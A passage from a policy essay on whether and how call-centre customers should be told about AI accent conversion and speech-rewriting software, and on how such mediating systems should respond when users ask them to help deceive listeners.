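Shawn Zhang of Sanas told HR Reporter that disclosure is a matter for regulators and the employers who use the software. This is partly right, because Sanas never talks to the customer, while the employer controls the phone line and knows where its workers are. The federal discussion paper also puts deployers, not only developers, "on the hook", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency*. But a vendor can still do its share by giving deployers an accurate sentence to play to customers and building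 the software so that the phone system can detect when it is on.

If disclosure lowers trust, as experiments on other uses of AI suggest, leaving the decision to employers alone would put honest companies at a disadvantage, because they would lose trust while competitors that stayed silent kept theirs. A rule that applied to everyone would remove most of that disadvantage. This is probably the best argument for the unions' demand that disclosure be mandatory.

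The unions want customers to be told about both the AI and the offshoring. Their members' jobs are at stake, and the announcement about offshoring would do more to protect them than the one about AI. Renee Sieber of McGill University, who isn't a union representative, made a similar argument to Global News, calling the software "a kind of deception" that could be "stealing Canadian jobs". It is better to consider the two announcements separately, because a customer can be wrong about the accent, the location or both.

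Christy Zhou Koval compares accent software with call recording. Companies already tell callers that they are recording, so she asks why they shouldn't also say "This conversation has been subject to voice processing". Companies could add that sentence right after the recording notice, at little extra cost. It would be less clear than the recording notice, though, because people know what a recording is, but few would guess that "voice processing" means an artificial accent.

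A company could argue that a tool for clarity needs no announcement, because customers who want to understand the worker may not care how the company achieves it. Gilhooley describes Telus's software as making pronunciation clearer without altering "the substance of what is being said". This argument works for software that only removes noise, but accent conversion can unintentionally mislead customers about where the worker is. Telling customers about the software also gives them a reason to question a sentence that seems odd.

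### Four ways of telling the customer

On the Ohio customer's call to Manila, her phone company could tell her about the accent conversion in any of four ways.

| Means | What she would probably still wrongly believe |
|---|---|
| Privacy policy | The accent is natural and the worker is in the United States |
| Recorded announcement | Anything that the wording leaves uncorrected, often the location |
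| Sentence from the worker | The worker is in the United States, unless the sentence includes the location |
| True answer when asked | The accent is natural and the worker is in the United States, unless she asks about both |

A privacy policy is useful to journalists and regulators, but very few customers will read one before they call. Telus Digital's post had been public for ten months when the unions testified, yet LeBlanc's evidence came from workers who had demonstrated the software. A web page is unlikely to inform customers if union members in the industry needed a demonstration.

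A recorded announcement reaches every caller and doesn't depend on the worker remembering to say it. But companies tend to write one message for all calls. Suppose a company converts accents on a fifth of its calls but tells every caller that software "may" change the worker's voice. Four out of five callers then hear a warning about something that isn't happening, and may suspect a worker whose American accent is real. The phone system should play the message only when the software is on, and only after choosing a worker, because it can't name the worker's country before then.

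A sentence from the worker, such as "It's my own voice, but software is changing my accent," can be more precise, and the customer can ask about it immediately. However, a worker with a call-length target has a reason to skip it, and it is unpleasant to begin every conversation by drawing attention to your accent. If the company also uses rewriting software, it would need to make sure the software doesn't change this sentence.

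On outbound calls, the worker should give the notice once a person is on the line, because a machine often answers. Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026), in *FEND*, examined 1,000 calls placed by AI voice systems and found that a person answered 48%, voicemail answered 45%, and an AI system answered 7% on someone's behalf. The mix may differ when human workers make the calls, but a recording that started at once would often play when no person was on the line.

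Customers are owed at least a true answer when they ask, and it has to address what they mean. If a customer asks "Is that your real voice?", a plain "yes" is defensible with accent conversion, which keeps the worker's voice, but it would mislead her about the accent. Waiting for her to ask isn't enough, because a customer who hears a convincing accent has no reason to ask about it. California's new right to reach a human on request starts in January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). That right, by contrast, can work because people who are stuck with a chatbot usually know they want a human.

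### Three announcements for the same call

Suppose the call centre in Manila also uses software that rewrites workers' words to make them sound more confident. The customer asks about a $50 overcharge. The worker says "I'll try to refund you today", but the customer hears "I will refund you today".

The company could play any of these announcements before the call. The times assume a speed of 160 words a minute.

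| Announcement | Time | What she may still wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| "This conversation is subject to voice processing." | 2.6 seconds | The accent is natural, the worker is in the United States and the words are the worker's own |
| "Software changes your representative's accent and may reword what they say." | 4.1 seconds | The worker is in the United States, and the promise of a refund is the worker's own |
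| "Your representative is in the Philippines. Software changes their accent and may reword what they say." | 6 seconds | The promise of a refund is the worker's own |

A vague announcement about voice processing is true but tells the customer almost nothing useful. She could take it to mean that the company records calls, removes noise or uses her voice to check her identity. She may well assume that the company is processing her own voice, because announcements about recording have led her to expect that. The announcement might also do harm, because the company could later claim that it had told her.

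The specific announcement corrects the customer's belief about the accent and warns her about the words. She may guess that the worker is abroad, since a company has little reason to change an accent that its customers already share, but she could also think the worker is an immigrant in Texas. Naming the country would remove that doubt and add less than two seconds to the announcement.

She knows from the announcements only that the software may have changed something, not that it changed this promise, and she can't check every sentence. So a notice is not enough when software rewrites a worker's words. The company should also send her a written record of what it has agreed to do, after the worker has checked it. While checking, the worker would notice the promise and could correct it before she relied on the money.

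The six-second announcement costs very little. Over a million calls it takes

1,000,000 × 6 seconds = 6,000,000 seconds ≈ 1,667 hours

If workers had to give the disclosure themselves, at the $12 an hour that Outsource Accelerator gives for South-East Asia, it would cost about $20,000 for a million calls, or two cents per call. If one customer in 20 then asked a question that took 30 seconds to answer, the total would rise to about $25,000. By comparison, a million five-minute calls take about 83,000 hours, and moving them from the United States to South-East Asia saves roughly $1.1 million at the same website's prices. A recording would cost even less, because it can play while the customer waits and takes none of the worker's time.

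So a company can't plausibly object to the six seconds, but it may fear that customers will trust it less, ask for an American or take their business elsewhere. Those reactions could cost far more than $25,000, but they would happen because customers care about what they have just learned.

### Duties that rise with the alteration and the stakes

The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency* argues for a proportionate approach based on risk, instead of a label on every use of AI. For altered speech, the risk depends on how much the software changes and on what the customer could lose. A reasonable set of duties would be:

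| Alteration | Routine call | Call about money, health or legal rights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise removal | True answer if asked | True answer if asked |
| Accent conversion | Spoken notice of the software | Spoken notice of the software and the country; customer repeats amounts and dates |
| Voice conversion | Spoken notice that the voice is artificial | Spoken notice of the artificial voice and the country; customer repeats amounts and dates |
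| Rewriting | Spoken notice of the rewriting; written record of any promise | The same notice, with the country; worker approves each change before the customer hears it; written record |

On a routine call, such as one about restarting a router, the customer loses little if she doesn't know which country the agent is in. She should still hear about the accent software, because giving notice takes little effort and she is unlikely to ask. If she is about to read out her card number, the country matters more, for the reasons the FCC gives in its proposal. A company that has advertised local staff should name the country on every call it sends abroad.

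The customer should repeat amounts and dates back to the worker, because the worker normally hears the customer's real voice. If the worker said "fifteen" and the converter produced "fifty", the converter might make the same mistake when the worker repeats it. If the customer asks "so that's fifty dollars?", the worker can hear the error.

Requiring workers to approve each change would slow conversation and make rewriting impractical on some calls. That seems acceptable, since a company that can't accept the delay when someone is discussing a debt or a prescription can let the worker speak unaided. Live translation needs an exception because workers can't check a translation into a language they don't know. Translated calls have to rely more on the written record, ideally after someone who knows both languages has checked it.

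The company that deploys the software should be responsible for telling customers about it. If a brand outsources its calls, the brand should make sure customers hear the notice, since they think they are calling the brand, and the outsourcer should tell the brand when the software is on. Customers should hear the notice before they give any information or agree to anything, and again if the company turns the software on partway through the call or transfers them to a worker whose speech it alters differently. Workers shouldn't be liable if the notice is missing.

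### Notice fatigue and abuse

ISED's discussion paper acknowledges that people may ignore labels if they are everywhere, and the same applies to spoken warnings. Exempting noise removal helps, since a notice about it would play on a great many calls and tell customers almost nothing. It also helps to play the notice only when the software is on, and to replace part of an existing announcement instead of making it longer. For example, the notice could replace the line telling callers that their call is important, since they probably have more need to know that their representative's accent is artificial.

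ISED also mentions the opposite risk, that people will assume anything without a label is authentic. This would be a serious problem if disclosure were voluntary. Once customers had heard a few companies announce accent software, they might assume that workers at other companies had natural accents. A company that used the software without saying so would then deceive them more effectively than before. This is another reason to make disclosure mandatory, at least for companies above a certain size.

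The risk that disclosure will expose workers to more abuse is harder to deal with. Telus says the software helps protect its staff from harassment, according to iPhone in Canada, and Zhang describes workers who face verbal abuse "eight hours a day". A customer who is told that the worker is in the Philippines may start the conversation angry. Even if the announcement mentions only the software, she could guess that the worker is foreign and be ruder because of it.

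A recorded notice gives workers some protection because it plays before they are on the line. If the company also offers a transfer, as in the FCC's sample announcement, a customer who refuses to speak to anyone abroad can switch without insulting a worker. Customers who stay may still be abusive, so the company should let workers end abusive calls without losing pay. Customers should be able to have rewriting turned off, since it affects what the company promises them. But the worker should decide whether to turn off accent conversion, because hostile customers could otherwise use the notice to demand to hear the worker's own accent and mock it.

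Nobody seems to have measured how much abuse naming the country would cause. A company could find out by naming it on a random half of its routine calls and comparing how often workers report abuse. If abuse were much more common on those calls, that would be a good reason not to name the country on routine calls. It would be a weaker reason on a call about someone's savings or medicine, where the customer has more to lose from not knowing and the company has other ways to protect its staff.

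## What should the system do when its user asks it to deceive?

A mediating system should pass on what its user says, even when the user is lying, unless the lie could seriously harm someone. It shouldn't make the lie more convincing, and it should never add a lie of its own. The user is usually the worker on the call, but could be anyone now that phones translate private calls. When the user is a worker, the company chooses the settings and can also ask the system to deceive.

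People have thought of go-betweens as either *conduits* or *participants*. A conduit passes everything on faithfully and leaves the speaker responsible for it, as interpreters mostly do. A participant is responsible for whatever it adds, which is closer to how AI companies want their models to behave. Neither idea is enough for software that sometimes repeats its user's words and sometimes changes them.

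### The conduit

American federal courts require their contract interpreters to interpret completely and accurately, "without altering, omitting, or adding anything". If a witness falsely says "I was at home" in Spanish, the interpreter says "I was at home" in English. Nobody thinks the interpreter has lied, because everyone in the courtroom knows the claim is the witness's. An interpreter who corrected the witness would be giving evidence.

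Medical interpreters have slightly more freedom. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, an American professional body, also requires accuracy in its code of ethics, but it lets interpreters speak up for a patient whose health, well-being or dignity is at risk. So even people whose job is to repeat what others say don't have an unlimited duty to do so.

An interpreter who translates a witness's lie is blameless only because everyone knows the interpreter is there. Listeners don't know when a system silently rewrites a speaker's words, so a vendor can't defend the practice by comparing it to interpreting.

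Telephone relay services for deaf people are the closest precedent for a mediating system. As the FCC described them in 2000, an operator reads the deaf caller's typed messages aloud and types the other person's replies. The federal rule for these services, 47 CFR 64.604, prohibits operators from "intentionally altering a relayed conversation" and requires them to relay everything verbatim unless the user asks for a summary or for interpretation of American Sign Language. Operators may help a caller with a speech disability, as long as the caller keeps control of the conversation and doesn't object.

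By that standard, software may smooth a stutter at the speaker's request, but an employer may not use software to make every worker sound more certain, because the workers then lose control of what they are saying.

Relay operators had to read out callers' messages faithfully and keep calls confidential, and fraudsters exploited this. When relay services moved onto the internet in the 2000s, anyone in the world could type a message and have an American operator read it aloud. Criminals abroad used the service to order goods from American shops with stolen card numbers, and the shopkeepers heard a fluent local voice. In 2012 the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit alleging that foreign fraudsters accounted for up to 95% of AT&T's internet relay calls, for which AT&T received about $1.30 a minute from a fund that the FCC oversees. AT&T said it had followed the FCC's rules.

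The relay rule makes an exception for illegal use of the phone system, but an operator who reads out one order can rarely tell whether the card is stolen. In 2012, the FCC's main remedy was to make relay companies verify users before handling their calls, rather than rely on operators to judge each conversation.

### The participant

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". "Anyone" could include people other than the user, such as a customer at the other end of the line. But the honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, which Claude makes in its own name, and not to *performative* assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view, such as lines in a role-play.

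If the listener knows about the translation, translating a lie is performative in this sense, so Claude could do it without lying. A silent rewrite is different because the customer doesn't know software chose any of the words. Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Deliberately strengthening a worker's promise without telling the customer fits that definition well.

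Whether Claude should help its user deceive somebody else is a separate question, and Anthropic's answer depends on the harm involved. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what it is told to do, and generally considers direct harm worse than helping someone else cause harm. So it would be worse for Claude to invent a promise unasked than to translate an equally large false promise on request.

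A call centre can't assume that every Anthropic model follows these rules. Anthropic says in its introduction to the web version of *Claude's Constitution* that it wrote the document for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model that a vendor licensed only to rephrase speech might be one of them.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, and honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Like Anthropic's rules, this value concerns the model's own honesty. Most of the protection for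 the other person on a call comes from the values of minimising harm and acting with care, which require the model to consider foreseeable consequences and the circumstances of the people affected.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict. A user who wants to sound more certain than they are creates a conflict between faithfulness to the user and honesty towards the listener. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also describes a new note that the model should not get around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly. By that logic, a model that isn't allowed to tell a customer something false shouldn't say it in a worker's voice either.

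The previous version of the Model Spec made a distinction that is useful here, between transforming a user's text and adding to it (OpenAI, 2025). Models could translate, paraphrase or correct text that a user supplied, even if they wouldn't normally write such text themselves, but they could not add new disallowed content or refine dangerous details. OpenAI reasoned that the user already had the text, so transforming it added little risk.

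This rule concerned things like dangerous instructions, and its reasoning applies less well to lies. A user who speaks only Tagalog already has the lie in mind, but he needs a translator to tell it to a customer who speaks only English. Even if the translator adds nothing to his words, it lets him deceive someone he otherwise couldn't. That is a good reason for a translation system to be less neutral than a spell-checker when the stakes are high.

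### Denying that the software is there

Both companies' rules mostly address a model that talks to people itself. Anthropic doesn't let businesses that deploy Claude instruct it to claim to be human when someone directly and sincerely asks. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a stricter wording: "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". These rules do little on a call with a human worker, who can truthfully deny being a bot.

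The case is harder if the customer asks "Is software changing your voice?" and the worker says no, because the system would then be voicing a denial of its own presence. An interpreter would be in the same absurd position if a witness asked her to tell the court that there was no interpreter in the room. The usual defence of relaying someone's words is that everyone knows whose claim it is, but that defence fails here because the listener doesn't know that anything is relaying them.

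A rewriter should therefore refuse to voice that denial and tell the worker why. A pronunciation converter can't detect the question, but a recorded notice at the start of the call would at least have given the customer the true answer.

Companies that sell synthetic voices have their own rules, mainly about whose voice a customer may use. In March 2024, OpenAI said that its partners in a small trial of its voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, had agreed not to impersonate any person or organisation without consent or legal right. The partners also had to get explicit consent from the original speaker and tell their audience that the voices were AI-generated. ElevenLabs, a large maker of synthetic voices, likewise forbids cloning someone's voice without permission.

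Policies like these deal well with a caller who imitates a real bank manager, but they do much less about a worker who pretends to be from Ohio, because an invented Ohio voice belongs to nobody who could object. OpenAI's disclosure condition would cover both cases, but a vendor can enforce such a condition only if it checks what its clients' customers hear.

### Relaying, improving and inventing a lie

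Suppose a worker in Manila says in Tagalog that he is in Toronto. A translation system *relays* the lie if it says "I'm in Toronto". It *improves* the lie if it says "I'm right here in Toronto, same as you", or speaks the sentence in a Canadian accent chosen to make it believable. If the worker says only "I can't tell you where I am" and the system says "I'm in Toronto", it *invents* a lie.

One way to tell these apart is to ask what the customer would have believed if she had understood the worker's own speech. If she would have believed the same thing just as firmly, the software only relayed the lie. If she would have had more doubts, the software made the lie more convincing. If she wouldn't have had the false belief at all, the software invented the lie.

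This test has an awkward result for accent conversion, because a converter can make a lie more convincing without changing a word. If the worker says "I'm in Toronto" in English, the converter can hide an accent that might have made the customer doubt him. It does this regardless of what he says, so the responsibility lies with whoever turned it on and chose the accent. Translation is different because a worker speaking Tagalog has no English accent for the software to preserve. The software has to give him one, and that accent shouldn't support a claim about where he is.

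### Six requests

The table lists six requests a user might make, the response that seems best for each, and when someone can realistically implement it.

| Request | Best response | When |
|---|---|---|
| Soften my accent | Comply, and tell the listener | When setting up the software |
| Make me sound local | Decline the disguise and offer clearer speech | When the vendor sells and sets up the software |
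| Translate my false claim that I am in Toronto | Relay it unchanged; warn the user if the system has good evidence that it is false | During the call |
| Remove the hesitation from my answer about fees | Relay it unchanged | During the call |
| Turn "we may refund you" into "we will" | Decline, and let the worker decide what to say | During the call |
| Make me sound like the customer's bank manager | Stop | Before the call, if possible |

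**Soften my accent.** The worker may just want to stop having to repeat themselves, and the system has no reason to question that. The customer would probably take the accent for the worker's own, but the notice at the start of the call prevents that mistake. People who think customers have no right to know about a worker's accent would have the system comply without the notice. Others would want the software to refuse to run unless the phone system had played the notice. The stricter design seems better suited to a company, which can easily arrange a notice, than to a private person calling a restaurant.

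**Make me sound local.** The program might produce the same sound as for the first request. But this user has described the false belief they want the listener to have, and the system shouldn't help create it. It can offer clear speech in an accent that doesn't suggest a particular place, or the local accent if the listener is told where the worker is.

Reasonable people will disagree most about this request when the user is protecting themselves. Suppose landlords keep telling a woman that the flat has gone as soon as they hear her accent, so she asks her phone to make her sound local in order to get a viewing. The landlord loses nothing he is entitled to, and she stops him from discriminating against her. It would be harsh for the software to refuse, and I doubt many people who accept racial passing would want it to refuse. A call centre that hides its location to save money has a much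 weaker claim, so a vendor could defensibly give individuals more freedom than companies.

**Translate my false claim that I am in Toronto.** The system should translate the claim as it stands, because the user is the one making it, the customer knows that a translator is speaking for the user, and a human interpreter would do the same. The system also probably won't know that the claim is false. The address on the user's account may be old, or he may be in Toronto for the week.

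If the system does have good evidence, such as a setting that places the worker in Manila, it could warn him that the statement seems wrong. This gives him a chance to correct a slip and makes him responsible if he goes ahead. Refusing to translate any statement the system knows to be false, as some people would prefer, seems worse than occasionally translating a lie about a city, because every user would then depend on the software's opinion of the facts. But if he is using the false location to get the customer's bank password, the system should stop, because the harm then goes beyond misleading the customer about where he lives.

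**"Remove the hesitation from my answer about fees."** If a worker says "the fee is, um, I think, forty dollars", the doubt is useful to the customer. The system should relay the answer unchanged or show the worker the correct fee on the screen, so that the worker can say "it's forty dollars" and be sure of it.

The case for complying is that people often hesitate for reasons other than doubt. The worker may stutter, or may know the fee and be searching for an English word. Someone who stutters should be able to turn on smoothing for the whole call, which is different from asking software to remove doubt from one answer about money. Even with smoothing on, the system should keep words like "I think" and "probably".

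Current systems may be poor at telling these kinds of hesitation apart. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four live voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on calls where a person's tone contradicted their words. In one test, callers agreed to volunteer at a food drive in a sarcastic voice, and every system signed them up in all five runs. Three of the four systems could usually identify distress, fear or sarcasm when asked directly about the tone of a recording, but they didn't act on it during the calls. A rewriter with the same weakness could detect a worker's doubt and still leave it out.

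If a worker asks the system to change "we may refund you" to "we will refund you", the system should decline, because it would be creating a promise the worker hasn't made. It could show the worker a message such as "This would promise a refund. Do you want to say that?" If the worker then says "we will refund you", the system should pass it on, since the promise is now the worker's own.

This resembles the approach in OpenAI's revised Model Spec. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model should raise consequences a person may have overlooked, but not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. People could disagree when company policy guarantees the refund, because "we will" is then more accurate than what the worker said. I would still want the worker to say it, since the software may have misunderstood which policy applies.

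If a user asks to sound like a customer's bank manager, the system should stop altering the voice altogether. Even if it relayed the user's words faithfully, the voice would mislead the customer about who is speaking, and she may give away her savings as a result.

Some exceptions are legitimate, but they depend on consent. The manager might have lost her voice to illness and want to use a copy of it, or a bank might have hired testers to find out whether its staff would fall for an impostor. A vendor can verify either case before a call, but it can't sensibly decide during one, when it has only the user's word to go on.

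### Fraud with altered live voices

Impersonating someone on the phone was profitable long before AI. The FCC cites complaints showing that older Americans lost $700 million in 2024 to people posing as a government agency or a well-known business. Phone calls started 41% of these scams, more than any other method. The FCC also notes that some people trained at foreign call centres have used that training to scam Americans. These figures don't show how many callers altered their voices, and most of them probably didn't need to.

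In 2019, in one of the earliest well-known frauds attributed to AI, the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a caller who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, believed the caller had used AI to imitate the executive, including his slight German accent. Nobody established what software the caller used, or whether it altered a live voice or played sentences prepared in advance. The victim had treated the accent as evidence of who was speaking, which is why software that can change accents freely is useful to criminals as well as call centres.

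The technology to imitate a specific person during a live call now exists. In 2025 the security company NCC Group reported that its testers had done this in calls to client organisations, with the clients' permission, and had persuaded staff to take sensitive actions. This is evidence that fraudsters could do the same, but not of how often they do.

### What a pronunciation converter can prevent

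A pronunciation converter doesn't process meaning, so it can't detect or block a lie. Its vendor has to prevent misuse in other ways, such as checking who its customers are before they make a call, as the FCC did with relay services. For instance, the vendor can confirm that a company exists and has the right to use the phone number it calls from. These checks were easier when vendors sold only to large call centres. Sanas now sells to individuals and small businesses too, and a vendor can't investigate every person who downloads a program.

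Limiting the choice of voices offers better protection, because it works even on a customer who passed the check. A converter like PHONOS needs a set of numbers that describes a voice. Users who can supply those numbers from any recording can sound like anyone they have a recording of, but if the program calculates them only from the live microphone, users can sound only like themselves with a different accent. A vendor of voice conversion could similarly offer only a short, fixed list of invented voices. This would stop a fraudster from using the software to imitate the bank manager, but not from using it to put on a reassuring accent.

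Logs help investigators after a user has deceived someone. Even a vendor like Sanas, which doesn't receive the audio, could record which account used which accent or voice, and when. Investigators could match those records with the victim's phone records, so the vendor would not need to keep any conversations.

### What a rewriter can judge, and at what cost

Rewriting and translation software has the words, so it could look for fraud during the call. The difficulty is that almost all callers are honest. If *p* is the share of calls that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful calls that the system catches and *f* is the share of honest calls that it wrongly interrupts, then the proportion of its interruptions that are justified is

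p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Bartelds and colleagues give rough numbers from one of their tests, in which the systems played a bank officer confirming a transfer of $8,400. When the caller sounded frightened, as if someone were forcing them to pay, the systems still approved 19 of 20 transfers. The researchers then told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested coercion. With that instruction, the systems referred 15 of 20 frightened callers to other staff, but also failed to approve transfers for 4 of 20 calm callers.

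Suppose a fraud detector did equally well, so *d* is 75% and *f* is 20%, and one call in a thousand is fraudulent. Out of 100,000 calls, it would catch 75 of the 100 frauds and interrupt 19,980 honest people. Only about 0.4% of its interruptions would be justified. If it interrupted just 1% of honest callers, it would still interrupt 999 of them to catch the same 75 frauds.

These numbers are only an illustration. The test used synthetic voices and few runs, and it measured whether systems detect fear rather than lies. Newer models may do much better. But if fraud were rare enough, most of the people interrupted by even a very good detector would be honest, so a system should save its most drastic responses for when the evidence is strong and the possible harm is large.

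How readily the system should refuse also depends on how much harm an interruption does. When software rewrites English into English, it can let the worker's original words through whenever it is unsure. A wrong refusal then does the user very little harm, because the customer can still understand the worker. Developers can therefore make such a system quite cautious about promises, prices and expressions of doubt. A translation system has no such fallback, since a customer who doesn't understand Tagalog gains nothing from hearing it. It needs much stronger evidence before it refuses, because a wrong refusal cuts off someone who may be describing an illness or trying to stop a payment.

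In either case, the system should tell the user when it is not doing what they asked. Anthropic wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector" that makes clear when it isn't helping, even if it doesn't give its reasons. A translator that deliberately mistranslated a suspected lie would deceive both people on the call, and its suspicion might be wrong.

Deciding what to do about the listener is harder. If the system stops because a user seems to be impersonating a bank manager, the customer may already believe that she has been talking to her bank. Wrongly accusing the user of fraud would be a serious mistake. But the system could play a short message telling her that software had been changing the caller's voice, and suggest that she ring the bank on the number printed on her card. That message would be true even if the caller is innocent, and it would give her what she needs to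 protect her money.
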